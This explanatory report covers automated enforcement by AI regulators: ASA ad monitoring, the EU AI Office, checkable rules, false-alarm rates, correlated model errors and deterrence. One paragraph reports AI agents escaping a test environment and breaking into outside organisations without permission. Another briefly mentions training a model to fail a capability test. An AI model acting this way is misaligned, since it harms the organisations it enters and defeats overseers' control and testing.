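# Automated enforcement by AI regulators: when to warn and when to act directly

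## What automated enforcement is and how far regulators have gone

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find and respond to breaches of rules. For decades, speed cameras have measured cars' speeds, compared them with the limit and started the paperwork for fines. AI extends this method to rules written in ordinary language, because a language model can read an advertisement or a company's safety document and judge whether it probably breaks a rule. AI also creates more to check, since companies now run AI systems that write, trade and operate other software around the clock, producing more than any team of inspectors could read. This raises the question of whether AI should do the inspecting.

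A *regulatory system* is software that checks AI systems for compliance on behalf of a regulator and responds to breaches. The AI system under inspection is the *regulated system*, and the company answerable for it is its *provider*. When the regulatory system finds that a breach is probable, it raises a *flag*, which has no effect by itself. The regulatory system can then issue a *warning*, which imposes no penalty or restriction; pass the case to a person; or take *direct action*, a restriction or penalty that takes effect without waiting for a person. Direct action on a *false alarm*, a flag raised on a system that complies, punishes a provider that did nothing wrong. But a warning about an agent that is already copying a hospital's records may come too late to help the hospital.

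### One case, from measurement to revision

Enforcement runs as a cycle. A regulator measures what is going on, detects a breach, responds, checks whether the response worked, and revises the rule or the detector before measuring again. This is the *enforcement loop*. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on advertising in all UK media, runs one with AI at the front end. Its Active Ad Monitoring system captures ads from social media, search engines and websites and filters them with machine-learning models. Staff then get a weekly list of the ads likely to matter, with an explanation of each possible problem, as the ASA describes it in a briefing note. The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024 and, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, nearly 60 million the year after. (CAP is the Committee of Advertising Practice, the sister body that writes the advertising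 code.)

The ASA regulates advertisers, not AI systems, but one of its cases involved software on both the advertiser's side and the regulator's. On 2 December 2024, a paid Google search ad for Phlo Clinic, an online health service, included the words "Weight loss Injections". All injectable weight-loss drugs in the UK are prescription-only, and the code forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. The monitoring system found the ad, and the ASA opened an investigation. According to the ASA's *Phlo Technologies Ltd* ruling, Phlo said in its defence that a Google tool had generated the text automatically. Phlo also said it had withdrawn the ad in December, before the investigation began. Google agreed that the ad broke Google's policies, but said the ad was removed after Google had received notice of the investigation.

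The ASA upheld the challenge despite this explanation. After taking advice from the medicines regulator, it concluded that consumers would understand the phrase as a reference to prescription drugs. The ad must not appear again in that form, but the ASA has no power to impose a fine. Marketing Beat's *ASA investigates series of weight loss drug ads* (2025) lists Phlo among the companies whose ads the ASA banned that July, seven months after the ad ran. The ad was long gone by then, so the ruling was more useful as a precedent than as a remedy.

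A company in Phlo's position has 21 days to ask for a review. According to ASA's *Independent reviews*, it must either present new evidence that it could not reasonably have produced earlier or claim that the ruling or the process behind it was substantially flawed. The Independent Reviewer is not part of the ASA's staff or its Council, which makes the rulings. But the Council makes the final decision on a reviewed case, so the procedure is closer to a reconsideration than to an appeal before a higher court.

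The ASA then settled what counts as advertising a weight-loss drug without naming it, in nine rulings published together, including the Phlo ruling. ASA's *How we're trimming down problem ads for weight-loss prescription-only medicines* explains that the phrase "weight loss pen" now counts, as do "GLP-1" (the class of drug) and a picture of an unbranded injection pen in an ad for such treatment. CAP put the rulings into an updated enforcement notice in September 2025, and monitoring continued under the more precise rule.

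CAP (2026) reports that in the twelve months from February 2025, the system captured over 95,000 ads from 44 advertisers, including about 35,000 ads for weight-management services. After people reviewed the flagged ads, CAP counted around 900 likely breaches. It told 46 advertisers to amend or remove ads, some after complaints from the public rather than because of the monitoring. One never replied, and CAP referred it to the pharmacy regulator. The share of ads in likely breach fell from 7% in February 2025 to 4% after a first notice in April and 1% after another in September.

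That is a good result, and the timing supports CAP's view that its own enforcement helped cause it. But CAP had no comparison group, and it added 14 advertisers to the original 30 along the way. The rate also depends heavily on how the rule is read. The ASA counted only ads that named a drug and found 80 among some 10,000 weight-loss ads between February and June 2025, a compliance rate above 99%. In the same months, CAP's wider count found first 7% and then 4% in likely breach. Judging an enforcement loop by its compliance rate therefore requires knowing which version of the rule the detector applied.

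In this loop, software captures, screens and flags ads, then repeats those steps after each intervention so that staff can measure the effect. ASA experts review the flags and decide whether any action is needed, as ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* explains. People also investigate, rule, conduct the reviews and rewrite the guidance. Press accounts sometimes blur this division of work. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits the system with having "issued" 68 formal rulings in 2025, 23% of the total. The Council made those rulings, though the system may have prompted the cases.

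A trial on alcohol advertising gives one reason to have people review a model's flags before a regulator acts on them. The ASA gave a language model the whole alcohol section of the code, with past rulings as examples, and had it assess nearly 6,000 ads. According to the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), experts judged about 40% of the flagged ads to be in breach or possibly in breach, a measure known as *precision*. The ASA also checked a sample of unflagged ads and estimated that the model had caught about 65% of the problem ads. These results are good enough to help reviewers choose which ads to read, but if the system had taken ads down by itself, about six in ten removals would have been of ads that the experts cleared.

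### Three things called AI regulators

The ASA is a regulator that uses AI. People also use "AI regulator" for two quite different arrangements, and the most important difference is where the power to act comes from.

A public agency that uses AI gets its authority from statute. The software has no authority of its own, so if it sends a notice or freezes a licence, the agency has done so and must answer for it. The ASA is a borderline case because the advertising industry set it up and still funds it, but bodies with statutory powers back it. That is why CAP sent the silent advertiser's case to the General Pharmaceutical Council, which can act against a pharmacy in ways that the ASA cannot.

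Markets and companies run other automatic controls because the law requires them to. Securities rules in the United States and the EU, for example, require firms with direct access to an exchange to run software that rejects an order above a preset limit before it reaches the market. The firm applies this control to its own orders and its customers', but it cannot fine anyone on the state's behalf.

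A company that runs AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) may also use a private guard program to watch them and block actions that break the company's rules. The guard program has no legal authority. It can stop an agent because the company gave it the access to do so, and its decisions bind nobody outside the company.

Much of the experimental work on AI watching AI concerns guard programs, and applying its findings to public agencies needs justification. An experiment may show that a guard stops bad actions quickly and cheaply. But an owner may switch off their own AI agent on a hunch, while a public agency that switched off somebody else's would have to show a legal basis, give reasons and perhaps defend itself in court.

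### Preventing a breach and punishing one

A regulator can try to prevent a breach, or it can detect and punish the breach afterwards. The ASA's campaign did some of both. Its rulings were mild punishments for breaches it had detected. Talks with Google and Meta, which the ASA mentions in a briefing note on weight-loss drugs, aimed to prevent breaches by keeping the names of prescription medicines out of ads. The strict form of prevention is a *hard block*, which stops an action and which the person taking it cannot override.

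A hard block takes effect immediately, even against people who do not care about penalties. Its weakness is that someone must decide in advance how to interpret the rule. A block on drug names would have missed most of the offending weight-loss ads, which showed injection pens or hinted at the drugs without naming them. The ASA also noticed influencers using generic phrases to avoid detection. A council that judges ads afterwards can decide that a picture of an unbranded pen counts as advertising a medicine, even if nobody anticipated such a picture.

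The two approaches also differ in how easily mistakes are noticed and corrected. An advertiser that the ASA wrongly rules against knows about the ruling and can ask for a review. If a filter wrongly refuses an ad, the ad never runs, the advertiser may rewrite it, and the error may go unnoticed. Prevention can also fail, as when Google's own tool produced the Phlo ad even though Google's policies already prohibited it.

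### How much a person has to do with it

Whether a regulator prevents or punishes, it has to settle how far people take part, and three degrees are worth keeping apart.

With *a person deciding*, the software may find, sort and recommend, but nothing happens to the regulated party until an authorised person approves it. The step where the process waits for that approval is a *human gate*. The ASA works this way. With *a person supervising*, the system acts first, and somebody watches what it does and can halt or reverse it. For example, a bank's fraud software freezes payments, and an analyst reviews them and releases the harmless ones. With *no person involved*, the system acts and nobody looks unless the affected party complains. The trading control that rejects an oversized order usually belongs here, because the market moves too fast for anyone to approve each rejection.

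An automated system can act directly only under supervision or with no person involved, because a human gate requires a person to approve the action first. The degree of human involvement can differ from step to step within one system. The ASA's software screened 60 million ads with no person involved, and none was needed because screening an ad does nothing to the advertiser. Knowing that a regulator "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore of little use without knowing which step the person controls and what would happen if they did nothing.

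### Where regulators stood in late 2026

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the public regulator with new powers over AI models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as a spokesman said in September, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

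Reports differ on how many people exercise these powers, largely because they count different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported 38 people in the AI safety team, presumably the same unit, another 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office.

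Some of the confusion comes from a second figure of 38. An Associated Press story, carried as 95.5 WSB's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), said the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". Those were posts that the Commission had proposed, and Soares notes that they still depended on the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the two units' combined staff as 71, with about 40 more positions expected during 2027. A fair figure for enforcement staff is therefore roughly 70, about half of them on the technical side. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

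The office first used its powers within weeks, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, who represents providers and so was well placed to know the date, gives it as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the letters went out on 1 September, to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported at the time that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler, the office put extra questions to providers whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a large scale.

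The requests followed security incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office questioned both companies about them after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

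The AI Office has far heavier sanctions than the ASA but, judging by its first months, a much more limited way of measuring compliance. It asks providers for documents, and it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. All of these depend on someone choosing to give it information. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). National authorities, which are to enforce much of the Act against other AI systems, were further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, a step due the previous August.

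Financial supervisors also use AI in the measuring step. Agencies use it to monitor communications and exposures (the sums that firms stand to lose if a trade or a borrower fails), according to Davis (2026) in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*. This monitoring produces flags, and letting the software act on them is a separate decision.

Neither the ASA's procedure nor the AI Office's first round of letters involves one AI system acting directly on another. The Phlo case comes closest, but there an AI monitor only flagged an ad that an automatic ad writer had produced.

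## Which rules a machine can check, and how many alarms will be false

Software can decide by itself whether a company has broken a rule only if the rule leaves nothing to interpret. It can check a duty to keep logs for 24 months by comparing two dates, but somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate disclosure. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses these examples to separate conditions that a fixed check can settle from conditions that need a judge. Lawyers make nearly the same distinction between rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, and standards, which get much of their content when somebody judges the conduct afterwards.

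One sentence of law often contains both kinds of condition. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, so each condition has to be sorted separately. Using a language model to compare two dates wastes a little money, but using simple code to decide what is material is a more serious mistake. The code will pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and nobody will notice that materiality was never assessed.

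Rhodes tested whether language models can do this sorting, using 832 conditions and four models from three companies. The models agreed almost perfectly on deliberately clear cases. Agreement between pairs of models fell to 0.20–0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). At least one model dissented on 65% of the AI Act conditions.

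Picking the most cautious model does not help, because each model's caution varied with the text. GPT-4o wrongly classed 1% of the judgement-based conditions in the regulatory texts as checkable, but 71% of those in the rulebook of a working credit agent. That rulebook has field names such as "customer_consent_logged", which make a condition look like a database lookup. If the agent fills in the field itself, the check only confirms what the agent recorded. The 71% is based on 24 conditions, and all four models are now old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, at 92%.

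A regulator can more easily sort rules by whether a machine can check them than the firms Rhodes has in mind, which must apply thousands of rules that others wrote. Rhodes's AI Act set has 175 conditions, few enough that lawyers could sort them by hand and publish the result. The list could also help establish where full automation is legal, because some laws allow it only where the official has no discretion.

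### Labels, files and adequate governance

A missing label does not prove that an AI provider broke the rules. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. But Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. Text is especially hard to check. Ordinary editing weakens a watermark, and unmarked human writing can resemble machine output, so the test they propose can come back "inconclusive". A text without a detectable mark may come from a provider in breach, from a compliant provider whose customer rewrote the output, or from a person.

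A regulator can avoid part of this problem by prompting the provider's system itself, because it then knows where the text came from. But it still needs a detector it can trust. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Article 50 requires neither a shared test protocol nor an independent audit, and that it lets vendors control the interfaces others use to detect their marks.

Many of the most important duties for AI are even less like a numerical limit. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compare four regimes: the AI Act, data protection, UK financial services and the rules for online platforms. They argue that in all four, a company's main duty is to set up suitable governance, which means identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failures and correcting them. Some of these regimes prescribe outcomes, which on paper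 makes the reason for a failure irrelevant. In practice, regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies are often more lenient towards companies that followed it. Governance can also only reduce a risk, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real obligation is close to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

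If this argument is right, a regulatory system that catches an AI agent doing something harmful has found only evidence of a breach. To establish the breach, someone must examine what the provider knew and did beforehand. The argument is weaker where authorities enforce outcomes strictly, as Italy's data protection authority did in March 2023 when it temporarily banned ChatGPT over personal data in its answers.

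The AI Act also contains many duties that a regulator can verify with yes-or-no checks, such as whether testing took place, whether the documentation exists and whether the company reported an incident. Reed and colleagues accept that these checks take no qualitative judgement, but object that compliance improves safety only if the legislator guessed correctly which processes would prevent harm. Other duties combine a fixed requirement with a qualitative judgement. For example, companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it when they have reason to think it may present a risk. The duty to suspend is absolute, but deciding when it applies takes judgement.

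Experts can disagree about whether risk management is adequate. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three legally trained reviewers scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement was moderate, and they gave one excerpt about risk management for credit scoring a 1, a 5 and a 5.

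The best model in that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median reviewer on all but seven excerpts. That is impressive for a model now well over a year old, but it measures only agreement with the median. The median for the credit-scoring excerpt is 5, so a model that answered 5 would get full marks even though one reviewer in three saw an almost certain breach. Models also differed in leniency, and o3 mini scored more than half the excerpts above the median. A provider that lost its licence because of such a score could reasonably object that another reviewer or model might have scored it differently.

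### Turning open rules into numbers

The alternative is to rewrite the standard until a machine can check it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) does this for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, with 43 checkable criteria. In a trial on two systems, the criteria reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. Because the Act does not supply thresholds, the paper openly states every one it uses. For fairness, for example, somebody had to choose eight statistical proxies, which will miss any bias they do not measure. A regulator that adopts such thresholds is making policy and should consult on them as it would on any other rule.

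*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that existing tools more often identify the legal category a company may fall into than assess the duties that follow. Only four of the checkers covered record-keeping, one of the more mechanical subjects in the Act.

Even a clear rule can be coded incorrectly. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes tax software as computational law's clearest success, since its inputs are mostly numbers and its reasoning mostly arithmetic. It also reports a January 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran without error but encoded the wrong rule. One was supposed to keep satellites more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, but it measured distance along the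 Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as touching it. Wiles accepted all three at the time and found the mistakes only when preparing the paper. Today's models would surely do better on these sentences, but a coded rule should still be tested on cases where a wrong version would give a different answer.

### The Inspector and the Mechanic

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating repairs as well as compliance checks. They argue that AI systems change too fast and have too many parts for people to keep them compliant by hand. In their design, an *Inspector* diagnoses breaches and a *Mechanic* fixes them.

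The Inspector starts by collecting everything relevant to compliance, including training data, logs, human oversight arrangements and the system's intended use, which determines the rules that apply. If it finds no breach, it stops. Otherwise it must give the Mechanic a diagnosis specific enough to act on, such as one that identifies a particular dataset and the provision of Article 10 that its errors violate. A verdict of "non-compliant" or an overall score would be useless to the Mechanic.

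The Mechanic then chooses a tool. It might correct the dataset and retrain the model, or use machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data without full retraining. Since a repair can make the system perform worse, the Mechanic also monitors accuracy and cost and abandons any repair that exceeds the developer's limits. When the Mechanic has finished, the Inspector audits the system again, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. If the two get stuck in a loop, the controlling program can take a more severe step, such as pausing the AI system.

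Nobody has yet built this design in full. It grew out of an earlier project, Compliance Cards, which Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology described in December 2024. That project combined machine-readable labels for a system's datasets and models with an algorithm that uses the labels to predict whether the whole system complies with the Act. The Mechanic would need tools for problems that researchers have not solved, and the Inspector would often depend on information from suppliers that it cannot verify. Marino and Lane also concede that if compliance has grey areas, the whole approach faces a serious problem.

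For public enforcement, the most useful feature is that the parts can belong to different organisations. A regulator could run the Inspector while the provider keeps the Mechanic, so that the regulator never edits anyone's model. The drawback is that an outside Inspector may have too little access to the system to give a detailed diagnosis.

The repeated audit has a weakness of its own. Suppose the Inspector misses 5% of breaches, and the Mechanic submits ten repairs that all fail to fix the problem. If the Inspector's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that at least one bad repair passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A limit on the number of attempts, or a different inspector for the final audit, would reduce this risk. (Readers who go to the original should know that Marino and Lane call this error a "false positive", because their Inspector's positive finding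 is compliance. It is the opposite of a false alarm.)

### If compliance becomes cheap

Checking is expensive today. One estimate that Marino and colleagues cite puts the cost of an AI Act assessment at €7,500 per system, and such costs burden small companies most. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI progress will lower these costs, because agents that can do a wide range of computer work will also be able to run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. The same level of safety would then cost less, which would somewhat weaken the usual objection that regulating early burdens a young industry.

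O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an *automatability trigger*, a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until compliance with it can be largely automated. Their example is a ban on exporting the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for this, and a small firm may be unable to afford it. Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test was available to all affected firms for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. The AI Act instead sets fixed dates that apply whether or not anyone has built tools to automate compliance.

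O'Keefe and Frazier raise most of the objections themselves. The dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that tests for it, in which case the law comes too late. Officials would have to measure how far AI has cut compliance costs, which is hard. In the pathogen example, a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training signal and reward a model for failing it. Some compliance costs will not fall, because software cannot guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release.

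Timing seems to me the most serious of these for this example, because the trigger delays protection against an engineered pathogen until a cheap test exists. The idea is much more attractive for paperwork duties, where a delay does little harm.

### How many flags are false

A regulator cannot work out how many of its flags will be right from a 1% error rate alone, because the number also depends on how common breaches are.

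Suppose that 1% of 10,000 regulated systems, or 100, are in breach, and that a detector catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of compliant systems. It will catch 95 of the 100 breaches and miss five. It will also raise 198 false alarms among the 9,900 compliant systems. Of the 293 flags in total, 95 are correct, so precision is about 32% and about two-thirds of the flagged systems are compliant.

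In general, if *b* is the share of systems in breach, *c* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of compliant systems wrongly flagged, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger has 1% error rates. If 1% of systems are in breach, checking 10,000 systems at those rates would produce 99 correct flags and 99 false ones. If only one system in a thousand is in breach, about ten out of eleven flags would be false.

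Successful enforcement therefore makes a detector's flags less reliable. In CAP's campaign on weight-loss ads, the share of ads in likely breach fell from 7% to 1%. Over such a campaign, the precision of the detector in the example would fall from 78% to 32%, without any change in the software. If a regulator measured precision during a pilot, when breaches were common, and let the system act directly on that basis, the figure would be out of date once enforcement had made breaches rare.

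The example also assumes that the detector runs only once. If it ran every week and its errors were independent from week to week, about 65% of compliant systems would receive at least one false alarm within a year. Real detectors tend to produce the same result for an unchanged system, so the true share would be lower, but the same providers would be falsely flagged repeatedly.

### What a second check adds

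One remedy is to check every flag with a second detector. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would confirm about four of the 198 false alarms (2%) and about 90 of the 95 real breaches (95%). Precision would rise from 32% to about 96%.

If both detectors must flag a case, they miss almost ten breaches out of 100, where one detector missed five. A regulator could send the cases on which the detectors disagree to a person, but there would be about 199 of them, and the reviewer would read roughly 42 files for each breach found.

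The 96% holds only if the errors are independent, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine judges with that correlation carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

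If two checks each err at rate *e*, and their errors have correlation *r*, they err together at rate *e*² + *re*(1 − *e*). In the example, if *r* is 0.39, about 80 false alarms remain after the second check instead of four.

| Checks that must agree | Breaches caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two with independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
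| Two with errors correlated at 0.39 | 92 | 80 | 54% |

Kohli's items were short sentences with no legal content, so the last row is an illustration, not a forecast. But models seem no less prone to shared errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A regulator that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two models that make many of the same mistakes.

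Changing the type of model may not make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times and found that its consistency did not indicate whether the condition was checkable.

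A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. If a language model flags a provider because its safety report seems to omit a required test, a second model reading the same report may well misread the same ambiguous paragraph. Requesting the test's log files would settle whether the provider ran the test, however the report is worded.

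## When a warning is enough for companies and people

A warning is the cheapest way for a regulator to act on a flag. It does little harm to a provider that turns out to be compliant, and some companies need nothing more. Of the 46 advertisers that CAP told to amend or remove ads in its weight-loss campaign, only one never replied. But a warning carries no penalty by itself, so its effect on a company that broke the rule on purpose depends on what the company expects to happen if it continues.

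### The cost of ignoring a warning

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of rational crime, in which a company obeys a rule only if breaking it costs more than it brings in. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a breach, *F* the penalty and *g* the company's gain. The penalty deters the breach if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*.

This is the *deterrence condition*. It describes a company that cares only about money, judges a risk by its average cost and knows all three numbers.

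Suppose that a breach earns a company 100 per period, that the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting it in each period, and that the regulator fines only companies it has already warned. If the fine is 1,000, a warned company loses 200 on average for each further period of breach and earns only 100, so it stops. Before the warning, it risks no fine, so it can continue until the regulator detects the breach, which takes five periods on average (1 / 0.2), and keep the 500 it earns in that time. If the fine is only 400, the expected loss after the warning is 80 per period, which is less than the 100 the company earns, so it does better to ignore the warning.

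| Chance of detection per period | Fine after a warning | Expected loss per further period | Does the warning work? | Average gain before the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | Yes | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | No | 500 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | Yes | 200 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | Yes | 100 |

If detection is certain, the breach lasts one period and any fine above 100 prevents a repetition. Better detection therefore makes a warning stronger, because ignoring it becomes more expensive, and the warning also comes sooner. How much sooner depends on the length of a period. Five periods are five hours for software that checks a system hourly and five years for an inspector who visits annually.

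The regulator can also make it less attractive to wait for the warning. It could require a warned company to prove, at its own expense, that it has stopped. To deter the first breach as well, this expense has to meet the deterrence condition in place of the fine. It must be at least 500 if the chance of detection is 20%, but only 100 if detection is certain. An independent audit might cost that much, but a reply form would not. However, a company warned because of a false alarm would also have to pay for the audit.

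False alarms also make the fines that back up warnings less of a deterrent, because a company gains less from complying if the regulator may fine it anyway. If a compliant company has a chance *f* of a wrongful fine, the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*. In the example, the lowest fine that deters is 500 without false alarms, 556 if *f* is 2% and 1,000 if *f* is 10%. Warning first helps because a wrongly flagged company can respond before the regulator fines it.

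### Why companies may comply when fines are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American environmental regulators inspected most sources of pollution infrequently and rarely fined the violators they found, yet people believed that the sources complied most of the time. The deterrence condition seems unable to explain this. Harrington's solution, as Nyborg and Telle (2004) explain in *A dissolving paradox*, was that a regulator with limited penalties can get more compliance from those penalties by treating recent violators more strictly than everyone else.

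In the example, suppose the regulator keeps two lists. It inspects companies on the ordinary list with a 20% chance per period, and if it finds a breach, it only moves the company to a watch list. There it inspects with a 50% chance, fines any breach, and returns the company to the ordinary list if it finds none. The deterrence condition alone would require a fine of at least 200 (100 / 0.5) on the watch list.

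But a watched company also wants to get back to the ordinary list, where it can break the rule without a fine. The value of being on the ordinary list rather than the watch list, *D*, is this period's 100 plus whatever advantage is left next period. A company on the ordinary list has an 80% chance of still being there next period, and a company that complies on the watch list has a 50% chance of moving there, so 30% of the advantage is left. If the company values future gains as highly as present ones, *D* = 100 + 0.3*D*, or about 143. Complying on the watch list brings a 50% chance of gaining this, worth about 71. The expected fine has to cover only the other 29 of the 100 the company would gain by breaking the rule, so at 50% detection a fine of just over 57 is enough.

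This form of deterrence takes few resources, but the regulator has to tolerate many breaches. The company breaks the rule whenever it is on the ordinary list, which is five periods out of seven. A warning that expires quickly and leaves a clean record has the same weakness, because the company can then break the rule again without a penalty.

How well the mechanism works outside the model is uncertain. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results need not hold if companies differ and the regulator does not know what compliance costs them. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the two-group game on people in a laboratory. The participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts, which a simple model of imperfect rationality could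 explain. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offered a different reason for leniency, that the agency tolerates breaches in some areas to get better compliance in others.

Nyborg and Telle doubt that there was much of a paradox to explain. Norway's pollution authority seemed to fit Harrington's description, since it inspected self-reporting firms only once every 27 months on average and seldom had anyone fined. But when Nyborg and Telle separated minor breaches from serious ones, they found that minor breaches, which the authority treated mildly, were common. Serious breaches carried a credible threat of harsh punishment and were rare. The deterrence condition predicts this pattern. Nyborg and Telle also note that two of the American studies often cited on lax enforcement reported many violation rates far above 50%.

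Infrequent inspections can still detect lasting problems, though they tend to miss brief violations. An inspector who comes every other year will almost certainly miss someone who spends five minutes a month pouring a hazardous liquid into a river. But given several days to interview staff and read the books, the same inspector would probably notice that a firm had no working system for environmental control. Similarly, an AI regulator would find it harder to catch an agent that misuses its access for a few minutes than a provider that keeps no logs.

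The Norwegian inspectors could also recommend an earlier return visit when they found no breach but suspected that something was wrong. In the records from 1992 to 2002, firms whose inspectors had recommended more frequent inspection got their next visit substantially sooner than others in the same risk class. This shows that the authority acted on its inspectors' judgement, but it doesn't show that doing so reduced pollution. Still, software that records only whether a firm passed or failed would leave out the inspectors' suspicions.

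### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that warns first needs to decide what comes next. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed an *enforcement pyramid*, with the mildest response at the bottom and the harshest at the top. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses that response. The regulator moves up if the company refuses to comply and becomes cooperative again once the company cooperates. A *sanction ladder* is a published sequence of this kind, in which the responses grow heavier with repeated breaches. It lets companies work out how the regulator will respond to their next breach.

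Ayres and Braithwaite give several reasons for starting with persuasion. It is cheap, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also antagonise people who meant to comply. In fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who made expensive improvements even though the regulator never prosecuted anyone. They did so because the law required it or because they agreed that residents would benefit. A regulator that treats such managers as if they cared only about money risks losing their goodwill.

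The third reason is that inspectors learn less from employees when they arrive as tough law enforcers. In coal mines, safety directors sometimes took the inspector aside, described a problem that head office would not pay to fix, and pointed to the files that proved it. Monitoring software doesn't allow for these conversations, so a regulator that replaces visits with software needs another way for employees to report what they know.

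The harshest powers, at the top of the pyramid, matter even if the regulator seldom uses them. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) that persuasion and education lead most taxpayers to comply when they know that a legitimate authority can coerce them. A regulator also needs powers in the middle of the pyramid, because an agency that can only take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a small breach. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since it can use several milder powers before it considers recalling a model.

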